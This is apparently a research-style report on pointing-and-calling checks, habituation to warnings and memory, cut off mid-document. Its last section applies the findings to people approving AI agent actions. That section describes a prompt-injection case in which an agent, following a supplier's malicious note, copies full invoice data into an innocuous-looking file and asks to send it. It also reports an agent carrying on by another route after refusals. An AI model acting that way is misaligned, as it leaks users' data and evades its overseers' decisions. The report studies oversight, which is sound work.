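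In the diffusion model, slowing down on some decisions can cause more errors than it prevents if the worker has to make up the time on others. Suppose a worker starts with a bound of 1.86 and an error rate of 2.38% on all her decisions. Raising the bound to 2.78 on a hundred of them prevents two errors but takes 99 extra units of time. If she makes up that time by lowering the bound to 1.5 on other decisions, each of those takes 23% less time, but her error rate on them doubles to 4.7%. She has to hurry about 240 decisions to get back on schedule, and makes between five and six extra errors on them.

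This could still be worthwhile if the errors she prevented were much more dangerous. At the factory in Fukushima, a worker might reasonably take a little less care over where she puts an empty container to look twice for a colleague under the hydraulic lid. Sudo and Kiyohara recommend that a factory consider dropping a less important check when it adds a new one.

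## Does having to recall something before acting do the work?

Having to recall something probably helps when a worker needs information that is no longer in front of her, such as a temporary speed limit she heard ten minutes ago. It might also help her concentrate. Students' minds wander less during a lecture if they have to answer questions about it along the way, although the largest experiment found only a small effect. But a worker can confidently recall the wrong thing, and having to recall something at a bad moment can cause errors.

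### Reading, naming and retrieving

A driver who calls out her speed reads it off a dial, but to state the speed limit from memory she has to recall it. Naming the colour of a signal falls between the two. To say "red", she has to recognise the colour and find the word for it, but the signal supplies nearly everything she needs.

One way to tell remembering from reading is to imagine covering the object before the worker looks at it. She could still state the speed limit, but not her speed or the colour of the signal. A listener can't always tell which she is doing. A conductor who calls "departure 9.14" may be reading her timetable or remembering it, and after a year on the same line she may not notice which.

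The difference between reading an instruction and recalling it matters because only recalling it can reveal that a worker has forgotten it. A plant worker who reads "close valve 12B" aloud will get it right even if she is about to forget the number. Takahashi and Haga's students likewise read each instruction aloud while it was on the screen and had to recall it only later.

Real checks often combine these demands. In *Intraoperative Time-Out to Promote the Implementation of the Critical View of Safety* (2021), researchers asked surgeons removing gallbladders to stop for five seconds before clipping or dividing the duct or artery, and to point out and state the criteria for going ahead safely. A surgeon has to recall the criteria from memory, but she can see whether the patient's anatomy meets them. If a pause like this prevents injuries, it is hard to know how much the recall contributed.

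### Bringing back the right rule

The main evidence that pointing and calling helps people recall something is a task-switching experiment by Shinohara and colleagues. In some sessions the rule for judging pairs of digits could change with every pair, and in others it stayed the same. When the rule could change, people responded faster, but no more accurately, if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. Participants did not find the task any more demanding when pointing and calling.

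The researchers think that calling the cue activates the rule in working memory. To switch rules, a person has to recall the new one, and she may do this partly by talking to herself. In experiments that support this idea, having to keep repeating an irrelevant word interfered with switching. Calling the cue aloud might help a person recall the rule as silent speech does, perhaps more reliably.

The check may also have helped just by giving people longer to prepare. Suppose someone needs 0.8 seconds to retrieve a rule and 0.6 seconds to apply it to the digits. If the digits appear 0.5 seconds after the cue, she needs another 0.3 seconds to retrieve the rule, so she responds 0.9 seconds after seeing them. If pointing and calling delays the digits by another 0.5 seconds, she has the rule ready and responds in 0.6 seconds. Her measured response time is shorter, even though she retrieved the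 rule no faster and took longer overall.

When one rule applies throughout, she has nothing to retrieve and responds in 0.6 seconds either way. So extra time would help only when the rule can change, but we would expect the same pattern if speech activates the rule. Shinohara and colleagues report that pointing and calling affected the preparation time, so it is hard to dismiss extra time as the explanation.

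Researchers could test this by having one group point and call after the cue, a second wait silently for the same length of time, and a third say "apple" while waiting. If speech activates the rule, people should respond fastest after calling the cue and slowest after saying "apple". If people only need time, waiting silently should help as much as calling.

When the rule could change, participants had to retrieve it whether or not they spoke, because they couldn't judge the digits without it. They called out the cue in front of them. If the researchers are right about speech, the experiment suggests that calling can help with a retrieval the task already requires. It doesn't show whether giving people something extra to recall would help, such as whether a driver who only needs to read her speed would make fewer mistakes if she also had to recall the limit.

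### Better memory later

Two well-known findings suggest that producing something from memory is more useful than reading it. The testing effect is that people remember material for longer if they have had to recall it than if they have only studied it again. According to *Enhancing workplace digital learning by use of the science of learning*, researchers think that recalling something strengthens the link between a cue and the memory it should bring to mind. The generation effect is that people remember a word better if they have worked it out from a clue than if they have read it. (The students who had to think of "cradle" in one of MacLeod's experiments were generating words in this way.)

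Like the production effect, both concern what people remember afterwards, so neither helps a driver when she recalls the limit and brakes. They may help the next time she drives that stretch, when seeing a particular bridge could remind her of the limit. That benefit would come from having recalled the limit earlier, and she might never get it if the check had her read the limit off a card each time.

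Recall can prevent an immediate mistake only if it changes what the person is attending to or knows at that moment. Researchers have studied its effect on attention mostly in students watching lectures.

### Tests that stop the mind from wandering

In *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures* (Szpunar, Khan and Schacter, 2013), students watched a 21-minute statistics lecture in four parts. After each part, they did a minute of arithmetic. Some then took a two-minute test on what they had just seen, with questions such as how a population relates to a sample. Others did more arithmetic instead and took a test only after the fourth part. The researchers had told everyone that a computer would decide at random when they took tests, and that a final test would cover the whole lecture.

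In the first experiment, with 32 students, those who took a test after every part of the lecture reported less mind wandering and wrote extra notes on 17% of the slides, compared with 6% for the others. They also answered 84% of the questions about the fourth part correctly, compared with 59%.

The second experiment, with 48 students, added a group who spent the breaks reading the test questions with the answers supplied. Once during each part, the researchers interrupted the lecture and asked students whether their minds had been wandering. The students who took tests said yes 19% of the time, compared with 39% for those who read the answers and 41% for those who did only arithmetic. With 64 interruptions per group, that is about 12, 25 and 26 reports.

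The students who read the answers saw the same material for the same amount of time as those who took the tests, yet they seem to have been no more attentive than students who saw none of it. Across both experiments, students who took tests during the lecture got 90% of the questions on the final test right, compared with 76% for those who read the answers and 68% for those who did only arithmetic. This is some of the clearest evidence that retrieving something can improve attention more than reading it does.

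Still, the students may have paid attention because they expected another test, not because they had just recalled something. By the fourth part, some had taken a test in every break and the others had taken none. Although the tests were supposedly random, the untested students could reasonably have concluded that none would come until the end. If expectation explains the effect, a driver might concentrate better because she knows her supervisor could ask her the speed limit, even if he seldom does.

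Note-taking could also explain part of the result. The students who took tests wrote more notes, and writing notes may itself keep the mind from wandering.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* (Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment and reviews two earlier ones by Jing and others. In all three, some students took tests during a video lecture while others reread the material. The table compares them with the second experiment by Szpunar and colleagues.

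| Experiment | Students compared | Mind wandering with tests | Mind wandering with rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, second | 32 | 19% | 39% |
| Jing and others, first | 36 | 21% | 24% |
| Jing and others, second | 36 | 3% | 15% |
| Welhaf and colleagues | 195 | 40% | 47% |

The difference is always in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable in the first experiment by Jing and others. In that experiment, they asked students only whether their minds had been wandering. In the second, they also asked what students had been thinking about, and the low figures of 3% and 15% exclude thoughts about earlier parts of the lecture. Students who took tests had more of those thoughts (20% against 10%).

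Adding them back gives 23% for the students who took tests and 25% for those who reread, nearly the same as in the first experiment. So the tests may have changed what students thought about without making them follow the lecture any more closely. Thinking about an earlier part of a lecture may help a student understand it, but a driver who is still thinking about the last signal may miss the next one.

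Welhaf and colleagues found no such increase in thoughts about earlier material. Their tests reduced unrelated thoughts only slightly. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who had reread the material would have more unrelated thoughts in about 58% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.99, so the results were about as likely if the tests had no effect as if they had one. The students who took tests also learned no more than those who reread the material.

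The timing of the difference does support a real effect. The two groups' minds wandered about equally during the first part of the lecture, before anyone had taken a test, and the difference appeared only afterwards. In the later parts, the rates of mind wandering were 42% and 51%.

Welhaf and colleagues did not let students take notes, so their tests could not have helped by encouraging note-taking. This might be one reason the effect was smaller than in 2013. The earlier experiments were also small, and small experiments that find a statistically reliable effect often overestimate its size.

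Tests may also help by showing students how little they know. Welhaf and colleagues describe two experiments by Pan and others, with about 50 students per group, in which one group answered questions on each part of a lecture before seeing it. These students rated their attention at 67 out of 100 in both experiments, while students who did maths problems instead rated theirs at 59 and 50. Students can hardly recall what they haven't yet been taught, so successful recall cannot explain this benefit. The students who answered questions may have listened more carefully because they had noticed a gap in their knowledge, or because they knew what to listen for.

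A worker making a familiar check, such as recalling the same limit every morning, rarely discovers such a gap because she already knows the answer. The lecture tests lasted two minutes and came every five minutes or so, whereas a call takes a second or two. The improvement in attention, if real, might not occur with recall that brief.

### A speed limit that is out of sight

Train drivers sometimes have to recall something whether or not a check requires it. A railway may set a temporary speed limit on part of the line during track work or heavy rain. The driver learns of the limit before her shift or by radio, then has to remember it when she gets there. There are trackside signals, but by the time she sees one it may be too late to brake.

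Sato (2023), in *Research on the Prevention of Prospective Memory Errors in Train Drivers*, discusses 18 cases of speeding at a Japanese railway. In about half of them, the driver had known about a temporary speed limit but forgot it when they reached the slow zone.

To act on a plan, a person has to remember at the right moment that there is something to do, and remember what it is. A rule that a driver must state the limit before leaving each station would help with the first by giving her a regular occasion to think about the limit, but she would still have to recall the right number.

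People can quickly forget what they meant to do if something distracts them. Sato describes an experiment by Einstein and others in which people noticed a cue but had to wait five seconds before responding. They forgot to respond about a quarter of the time. In a car simulator study by Bowden and others, 26% of drivers broke a changed speed limit when they had stopped at a red light, compared with 9% when they had a clear run.

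Sato proposes that train drivers call out a temporary speed limit before they need it. While waiting at a station, a driver would imagine slowing down in the restricted zone and say what she will do. Once moving, she would repeat the limit from time to time.

Two laboratory experiments gave some support to the idea that having to recall something before acting helps, but neither isolates the effect of recall. In the first, students had to press a special key whenever certain words appeared in a later task. Those who said the instruction three times and spent 30 seconds imagining themselves following it later remembered to press the key more often than those who had only heard the instruction, but they had also spent longer learning it.

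In the second experiment, students who repeated an instruction aloud until it was time to act remembered it more often than silent students, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But someone who keeps repeating an instruction keeps it in mind, so she doesn't have to recall it. Repetition may be a good way to remember a speed limit for two minutes, but it would be hard to keep up for an hour.

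Sato then tested the method on 30 working train drivers in a simulator of a line they knew. A controller told them by radio to stay below 25 km/h between two stations. The researchers then arranged for the train to overshoot a platform and to run past a signal that had suddenly changed to stop, and they made the driver inspect a level crossing. After each problem, the driver had to set off again and remember the limit.

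Four of 13 drivers who drove as usual broke the limit, compared with one of 15 who used the calls. All four had forgotten that they were in a slow zone. Sato left two other drivers out of the first group because they had called out the limit without being asked. The result is encouraging, but with so few drivers, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

### Recalling the wrong zone

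The driver who broke the limit despite making the calls remembered that there was a limit but got its end point wrong. When the controller gave the instruction, the driver correctly repeated that the limit applied from station D to station F. About 20 seconds later, the driver called it out as D to E. The driver made the same mistake in every later call and sped up after E.

Sato found a statistically reliable benefit after excluding this driver for not making the calls correctly. But the driver had made the calls and recalled the wrong zone. This exclusion removes the method's only failure, and a railway that adopted the calls would have to expect some failures of this kind.

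Repeating the instruction back showed that the driver had heard it, but did not show whether the driver would still remember it correctly 20 seconds later. The later calls may even have strengthened the false memory. Sato recommends that drivers write the instruction down and look at the note now and then. Japanese drivers normally write such instructions down, but Sato had left out this step to save time and make speeding more likely.

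A written note is most useful if the driver recalls the limit before she reads the note. Suppose she misremembers a limit 2% of the time and misreads her note 1% of the time. If she only reads the note, she is wrong 1% of the time. If she first says the limit from memory and then checks the note, she will miss an error only if she makes both mistakes and arrives at the same wrong limit each time. If the mistakes are independent, that happens at most 0.02% of the time. The limit she recalls will differ from the one she reads about 3% of the time, and she will have to look again.

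She needs to recall the limit before she reads the note, because afterwards she may only be repeating what she misread. Even then, mistakes in recalling and reading won't be fully independent in practice. A driver who is sure that the zone ends at E may see an E on her note, just as a nurse may read the drug name she expects. Saying her answer first could even strengthen that expectation. The benefit would therefore be smaller than the calculation suggests, but recalling first should still help whenever the note is clear enough for her to notice that it differs from what she expected.

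### Recalling without judging

A correct answer from memory shows only that the worker remembers it. A nurse may accurately recall a patient's usual dose and give it, even though his kidneys have failed since yesterday and the dose is now too high. She might catch the mistake if she had to say why the dose was right for him today. Similarly, an approver might recall which files are to be deleted without considering whether anyone still needs them.

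Recall can also direct attention away from what has changed. A familiar answer comes to mind easily because it has been right many times before. A worker may take that ease as a sign that all is well, though it is weak evidence that the answer is still right.

### Recalling at a busy moment

Recalling takes effort, and people do it less well when they are busy. Sato describes an experiment by Marsh and Hicks in which people had to respond to certain words while doing another memory task. They forgot to respond more often if they also had to make up random numbers, which requires continual decisions. Holding extra sounds or positions in mind did not have this effect.

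Recalling something can also add to the load. In another of Sato's experiments, 120 students responded to numbers and arrows on a screen but had to ignore arrows pointing in one direction, much as a driver in a slow zone must not speed up at a green light. In one half of the experiment, the background turned pink every 20 trials, and students then had to say from memory which arrow to ignore, for example "ignore up".

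Sato expected this to reduce errors, but the students responded to forbidden arrows more often than when they made no calls, even though they were slower. Sato thinks that watching for the pink background used up attention they needed to hold back their responses. Adding a condition in which students said "apple" when the background changed would show whether the watching or the recalling caused the extra errors.

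In a follow-up with 122 students, the background stayed the same and some students could say "ignore up" whenever they liked. They made fewer of these errors than students who said nothing, and did no worse on a second task they were doing at the same time. Students who had said it only beforehand, while imagining themselves ignoring the arrow, also made fewer errors. The differences were barely statistically reliable, but they suggest that people can fit recall around their work if they choose when to do it.

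Sato concludes that railways should let drivers decide when to make these repeated calls. A rule that a driver must state the speed limit whenever a lamp lights up in her cab would give her one more thing to watch for. Ordinary signal calls don't add this burden, because she has to look for the signals anyway.

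## Which of these effects last when the check is repeated hundreds of times?

The effects most likely to last are those that make a worker respond to something that changes between checks. Her own voice and gestures probably rouse her less as they become familiar, and she may keep pointing and calling after she has stopped looking properly. None of the studies described so far tested the method over months, so the best evidence on repetition comes from other tasks, especially how people respond to security warnings on computers and phones.

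### How a response wears off

Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway may wake at every train for the first few nights, then habituate and sleep through them. The standard definition of habituation, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles, so it doesn't cover a worker who points less firmly because her arm aches.

Thompson and Spencer first listed the features of habituation in 1966, and Rankin, Abrams and colleagues updated the list in *Habituation Revisited* (2008). The response to a repeated stimulus falls until it levels off. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while, but it falls faster after several rounds of repetition and rest. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a frequent stimulus also loses its effect sooner than an occasional one, although the response recovers sooner too. A subway conductor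 who makes the same call every two minutes should therefore get used to it faster than a plant worker who makes it twice a day.

Habituation can also spread to similar stimuli. Sharpless and Jasper played a 500-hertz tone to sleeping cats until their brain waves no longer showed signs of arousal in response. A 1,000-hertz tone still roused them, but a 600-hertz tone did not. The response to the original tone returned after minutes or hours of silence. If a conductor's voice affects her in the same way, changing "departure 9.14" to "departure 9.31" will do little to make her more alert, but a break might restore some of the effect.

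### How a check becomes a single routine

According to psychologist Gordon Logan's 1988 theory of automatization, people begin an unfamiliar task by working out each answer, and each time they store a memory of the problem and its answer. After enough practice, they usually remember the answer before they could have worked it out. For example, people who practise multiplying 3 by 18 start by calculating in steps and end up remembering 54.

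Logan describes this as a race between working out the answer and all the stored memories of it. Suppose each memory has a 1% chance of coming to mind before the person works out the answer. With ten memories, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 memories it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how a check that a new driver does deliberately could become mostly automatic after a few hundred repetitions.

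A new driver might notice that a signal is coming up, find it, raise her arm, see that the light is green and then say "signal green". At this stage, the colour determines what she says. But if that signal is nearly always green, nearly all her memories of approaching it include the words "signal green". Once the approach alone brings the words to mind, she can point and call without waiting to see the light. The check has then become one memorised sequence, though it looks the same to anyone watching.

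This is an inference from the theory, and it may not happen to every driver. In Boronat and Logan's *The role of attention in automatization* (1997), people practised searching pairs of words for members of a category, and they stored only the words they had attended to. So a driver who paid attention to the colour while learning the check should have stored it along with the call, and a red light would match those memories poorly. A driver who learned the check by rote may have stored little except the place and the words.

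Computer users seem to store their answers to security warnings in a similar way. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Sunshine and others in which people remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed. It also describes a study in which people ignored a risky warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, who ran that study, attributed the result to reduced habituation, but automatization explains it just as well, because people can't click a button from memory if it has moved.

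Habituation and automatization need different remedies. After a two-week holiday, a driver's own voice might seem fresh to her again, but she would still know the routine by heart. She would keep doing it automatically unless something prevented her from completing it without looking.

### Missing errors in a familiar order

A fixed routine can make people worse at finding errors, as Barshi and Healy (1993) showed in *Checklist Procedures and the Cost of Automaticity*. In three pen-and-paper experiments, people proofread sets of multiplication problems for errors, a task meant to resemble working through a spoken checklist. Some people got the problems in the same order in every set, while others got them in an order that changed from set to set.

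In the first experiment, Barshi and Healy timed people's reading to establish that a fixed order encourages automatic checking. They then put errors into the problems, and people found significantly more of them when the order varied. In the last experiment, they added alerts meant to interrupt the routine. People who received alerts also found significantly more errors than people who worked in a fixed order without alerts.

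A fixed order does not help, probably because people know what is coming next. Someone who has seen "7 × 8 = 56" in third place twenty times can recall it without reading what is printed there, and so miss "7 × 8 = 54".

The experiments did not test whether pointing or calling would have protected people who got the problems in the fixed order. A new experiment could easily test this by having half of them point at each problem and read it aloud. Reading aloud helps proofreaders with texts they haven't seen before, but it may not help as much with a page they almost know by heart.

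Varying the order isn't always possible, because a worker may have to close one valve before another. It also makes it harder for her to notice that she has skipped a step. Alerts don't change the sequence, but people can get used to them too.

### Pointing without looking

People in a hurry can keep pointing and calling but skip looking, the most important part of the check. In Kajita's second experiment, participants who pointed and called got faster during the task. Without time pressure, they left out no steps. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling, but later in the task they began to skip looking, which Kajita defined as turning the face squarely towards the text they were checking.

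This resembles a memorised sequence that no longer depends on the eyes, but Kajita suggests that participants found looking a nuisance and may have skipped it on purpose to save time. People who weren't rushed kept looking until the end, so repetition alone wasn't enough to make them stop, though one laboratory session is a short time in which to form a habit.

The direction participants faced was also a rough measure of what they saw, because people can read text out of the corner of an eye. The hurried participants may have seen more than this measure suggested. An eye tracker would show whether they had stopped reading or only stopped turning their heads.

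If the result holds up, it is a problem for supervisors, who can hardly tell where a conductor is looking. A conductor who is running late and knows her supervisor is watching has good reason to skip looking before she skips the gesture or the words.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Security warnings resemble safety checks in that people see nearly the same thing over and over and must still notice when it is different. Their attention starts to fall almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

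Vance and colleagues followed the decline for longer. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of 40 warnings, each of which appeared four times a day for three seconds at a time. They rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed from one showing to the next, for example by turning red or jiggling. An eye tracker counted how many times people's eyes came to rest on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth.

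People's attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight. Each time a warning was repeated, their eyes came to rest on it about 0.25 fewer times, or about 0.76 fewer by the fourth showing of the day than at the first. By the next day they had regained about 0.37, roughly half. The net loss was therefore about 0.39 a day, or 1.6 over the four nights, which is close to the measured fall of 1.75. The number of times their eyes came to rest on a warning fell more slowly when the warning changed.

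A second experiment tested whether people also stopped obeying warnings. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and compare apps from an unfamiliar online store. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students saw about five warnings a day, and about a third listed a forbidden permission.

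At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

Students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions before they started, so ignorance probably didn't cause the decline. Some may have stopped caring, since nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, and refusing one meant having to find another. But both groups faced these conditions, so they don't explain why students did better when the warnings changed. Those students may have paid more attention, or the animated warnings may have looked more alarming.

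The researchers' statistical model gives an estimate of what might happen with more repetition. It uses the natural logarithm of the odds that a student refuses a risky app. With the unchanging warning, this starts at 2.08 and falls by 0.027 for each warning seen, so it would reach zero, a 50% chance of refusing, after about 77 warnings. With the changing warnings, it starts at 2.32 and falls by 0.012 for each one, so it would reach zero after about 193.

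The second figure is an extrapolation, because the average student saw only about 71 warnings. Both figures leave out a temporary improvement after a day's rest, which was barely statistically reliable. Habituation usually levels off, so students might never have fallen that far. If the trend did continue, changing the appearance of a warning would only delay the problem by a few weeks. Returning to an old design may not help either. In an experiment by Kim and Wogalter, people became more alert when a warning's design changed, but when the old design came back, they were soon as habituated as before.

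In both groups, the listed permissions changed from one warning to the next. Students still stopped reading them, presumably because they could press the button without taking them in.

### Making people swipe or type

Software can make people do something with the text before they continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked people to answer as many pop-up boxes as they could in five minutes. Each box contained a line saying how many they had already dismissed, which they didn't need to know, and only the "yes" button worked. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. The researchers recorded whether people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

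Of the people who could simply click "yes" throughout, 14% obeyed the instruction at once. Another group also had no obstacles but saw the instruction after only 22 boxes, and 13% of them obeyed. Most of the drop in attention must therefore have happened within the first 22 boxes.

Others saw about the same number of boxes but met an obstacle each time. When they had to wait for a highlight to move across to the line before they could click, 59% obeyed at once. The figure was 58% when they had to move the cursor across the line from left to right, and 73% when they had to retype it. Moving the cursor across the line is a little like pointing at the text, and retyping it is a little like reading it aloud.

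The obstacles may have helped partly by being annoying, since someone tired of retyping sentences has more reason to look for a way to avoid it. But the difference is large, and in a follow-up the researchers tested more directly whether the obstacles still helped when repeated.

The first study could not show how far people's attention had fallen, because everyone saw many boxes before the instruction appeared. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* and added people who had seen fewer boxes beforehand. With an ordinary box, more repetition cut the proportion who responded to the change to about a third. It also weakened some of the designs meant to attract attention, but not the two that forced people to interact with the changed text.

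This is encouraging for pointing and calling, which also requires a worker to do something with the information. However, the repetitions took minutes rather than months. The text also changed each time because the count went up, so people could not retype a fixed phrase, whereas a driver who says "signal green" all day can repeat the same words.

Retyping also did not guarantee that people took in what they had typed. About a quarter of those who had to retype the line did not press "no" at the first opportunity, even though the line they had to copy out before pressing "yes" was an instruction to press "no". A few may have done this knowingly, since one participant kept going because the task was fun. But in another of the 2013 experiments, people saw what looked like a request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". One group had to retype the publisher's name, and of the 31 people who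 did so and went ahead with the installation, eight could not pick the name out of a list afterwards.

### When the dangerous signal is rare

In the earliest experiment on pointing and calling, participants had little reason to expect any one signal, whereas a real driver may pass hundreds of green signals for every red one. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is a worry in jobs such as baggage screening, where nearly every bag is harmless.

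One reason is that people treat their expectations as evidence. Suppose a driver decides on a signal's colour as soon as she is 97.6% sure. If red and green are equally common, she is wrong about 2.4% of the time, like the people in the railway institute's test who neither pointed nor called. As red becomes rarer, she begins each decision more confident that the light is green, and needs to see less before deciding that it is. The table shows what happens in the diffusion model if she takes full account of how rare red is.

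| Signals that are red | Reds she takes for green | Greens she takes for red | All signals she gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 46% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, she is already 99% sure the light is green without looking. That is more certainty than she requires, so she doesn't look, and she misses every red. Yet she makes fewer errors overall than when half the signals were red. A manager who counted only her total errors would think she had become more careful.

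Real drivers know that missing a red signal could kill people, whereas stopping at a green one only causes a delay, so they demand far more certainty before calling green. But the rarity of red signals, which they learn through years of experience, still pushes them towards calling green too soon.

Pointing and calling could be especially useful here if it makes a driver look at every signal, even when she feels sure of what it shows. But if the check has become a memorised sequence, she will call out what she expects to see. Experiments in which red is common can't show which of these happens, because nobody can do well in them without looking. The three-week study of app warnings may also understate the problem, since about one warning in three was risky.

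### How long each effect might last

The table applies this evidence to the five explanations for why pointing and calling might work.

| Explanation | What theory predicts under repetition | What researchers measured | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Fixed phrases come to need no thought, but naming something that changes goes on helping | Two designs that made people interact with changing text kept working over many repetitions (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | Fairly sure over minutes; unsure over months |
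| Pointing | It helps only as long as the eyes follow the finger | Hurried participants kept pointing but began to skip looking (Kajita) | Unsure, with one bachelor's thesis and a rough measure |
| Alertness | It fades as the voice and gesture become familiar, and partly returns with rest | Attention to warnings fell over five days and partly recovered overnight (Vance and colleagues) | Sure that people habituate to warnings; less sure about their own voices |
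| Pause | An enforced pause lasts, but one that depends on the worker gets shorter | People who had to wait noticed a change about four times as often as people who didn't (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | Fairly sure that a wait helps; unsure how long it goes on helping |
| Retrieval | It helps only while the answer changes and the worker cannot guess it | People missed more errors in a fixed order (Barshi and Healy), which is indirect evidence | Unsure, because nobody has tested it directly |

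The effect of speech on later memory should fade as well. A worker who has said "valve closed" at the same valve on 200 mornings may clearly remember saying it but not know whether she said it today.

The explanations also lead to conflicting advice about how often to use the check. Hashimoto's advice to save it for unusual moments makes sense if the check works by rousing people. But if it works by making them look, drivers should use it at every signal, because they can't know in advance which one will be red.

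A longer pause may make people refuse more requests without helping them tell dangerous ones from harmless ones. In one of their 2013 experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues made people wait either five or ten seconds before they could give a game access to their computer. With the longer wait, fewer people granted a dangerous permission (19% rather than 27%), but fewer also granted a harmless one (24% rather than 36%). Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

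The 2014 experiment could be adapted to test pointing and calling. Some participants would point at three green signals and call them before the first red one appeared, and others would do so for 300. Two more groups would only look at the same signals. If people who had called 300 greens missed the first red as often as those who had only looked at 300, the check would have lost its value. Each person could provide only one result, because after the first red they would be watching for another. The experiment would therefore need hundreds of people, but each would finish within an hour.

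### When recall becomes a habit

Having to recall an answer does not stop a check from becoming automatic, because automatic performance is itself a kind of recall. A driver who must state the speed limit from memory at the same bridge every day has to search for it at first. After a few hundred trips, the sight of the bridge brings back "limit 80" as easily as the sight of a signal brings back "signal green", and she no longer has to think about what the limit is today.

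Suppose the speed limit is 80 on 95% of days and 40 on the others because of track work. If the driver has forgotten the day's limit, she says 80 out of habit. She is right on 95% of those occasions, so neither she nor anyone listening discovers that she had forgotten. The check exposes only one lapse in twenty, although that one is the most dangerous. If the limit were equally likely to be any of five speeds, a guess would be wrong four times out of five, and somebody who compared her answer with the written instruction would catch most of her lapses. She would also have more reason to learn the limit properly.

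The answer has to vary in a way the person doing the check can't predict. In the pop-up experiments, the number of dismissed boxes went up by one each time, so anyone could have predicted it. This did no harm when people had to copy the line in front of them. If they had needed to give the number from memory, they could have added one to their last answer without reading anything.

To hold its drivers' attention, a railway could vary the question, since it can't make its speed limits unpredictable. Before leaving a station, a driver might have to state the speed limit on one trip, the next stop on another and the length of her train on a third. If she didn't know which question was coming, she would have to keep all three answers ready. But each check would cover less, and with three questions in random order, she would set off without stating the speed limit on two trips out of three.

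Alternatively, the railway could ask drivers to recall only what is new. Sato's calls worked like this, since the drivers had just learned of the temporary speed limit and had no habitual answer. But track work can last for weeks, and by the third week "limit 25" would be a habit too. A driver might call it just as confidently on the day the slow zone moved further down the line.

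## Would these effects carry over to a person restating what an AI agent is about to do?

Only some of these effects would carry over. Software can make an approver stop and read a request, but she usually sees a description of the action rather than the thing it will affect. If the description is misleading, she can still restate it perfectly. No published experiment appears to have tested having approvers restate an agent's actions before accepting them. The closest studies suggest that approvers do better when they can compare a request with what they asked for and with what the action would do.

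### Checking a signal and checking a description

A driver who calls "signal red" is looking at the signal itself. It can show only a few colours, and she learned in training how to respond to each. An approver usually reads a description of something that hasn't happened yet. She has to work out what the action would do, remember what she wanted, and decide whether the two match.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack that restating would not catch. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains malicious instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The approver could correctly restate this as "send report.csv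 to the auditor" and still not notice a problem, because the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable. She would need to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

If she approves, she has made an error of judgement, which pointing and calling would do little to prevent even if it worked as well in an office as on a railway. It could still help with the slips she makes when she accepts commands out of habit.

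Refusing a request is also less final for an approver than stopping at a red signal is for a driver. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. An approver is rarely as rushed as a driver, though, and can take ten minutes, ask the agent a question, or try the action on a copy of the data.

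### What remains of each mechanism

An approver who types the restatement instead of saying it probably keeps some of the memory benefit, since people also remember words better after typing them. But remembering the words is of little use to her if she decides at once, except perhaps when something goes wrong later and she has to work out what she approved. Reading aloud also helps proofreaders find mistakes, and that benefit would be more useful to her, but only if the mistake is in the words.

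Typing is also slower than speaking. At 40 words a minute, a ten-word restatement takes 15 seconds, while a railway call takes a second or two. But typing leaves a text that software can compare with the proposed action, whereas a driver alone in her cab may have nobody listening to her calls.

Pointing loses most of its value. The request is usually in the middle of the screen, so the approver hardly needs help to find it. Software could make her click on the part of the command that determines what it affects, but she would already have to know which part that was. The information she most needs, such as a list of the tables in a database, may not be on the screen.

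A person supervising an agent sometimes has several things to watch, and pointing could fix her attention on the wrong one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent using a screen that showed its written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Pointing at each step of the plan would have left them even less time to watch what the agent did.

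Any effect on alertness should be smaller, because typing takes less movement than stretching out an arm. An approver could stand up and call out each request, but she would probably get used to that as quickly as a conductor does.

The pause carries over best, because software can enforce it. But if the description of the agent's action is misleading, the extra time may just make the person more confident that it is right.

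Recall could matter more to an approver than to a driver. The rule for a red signal never changes, but an approver may have given the agent its instructions hours ago and forgotten the details. If she had to say what her instructions were before seeing the agent's request, she might notice that the request went beyond them. She could also misremember, so it would help to show her the original instruction afterwards. Hossain and colleagues quote the instruction word for word at the top of their experimental approval screen, so that people don't have to rely on memory.

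### One request and five forms of approval

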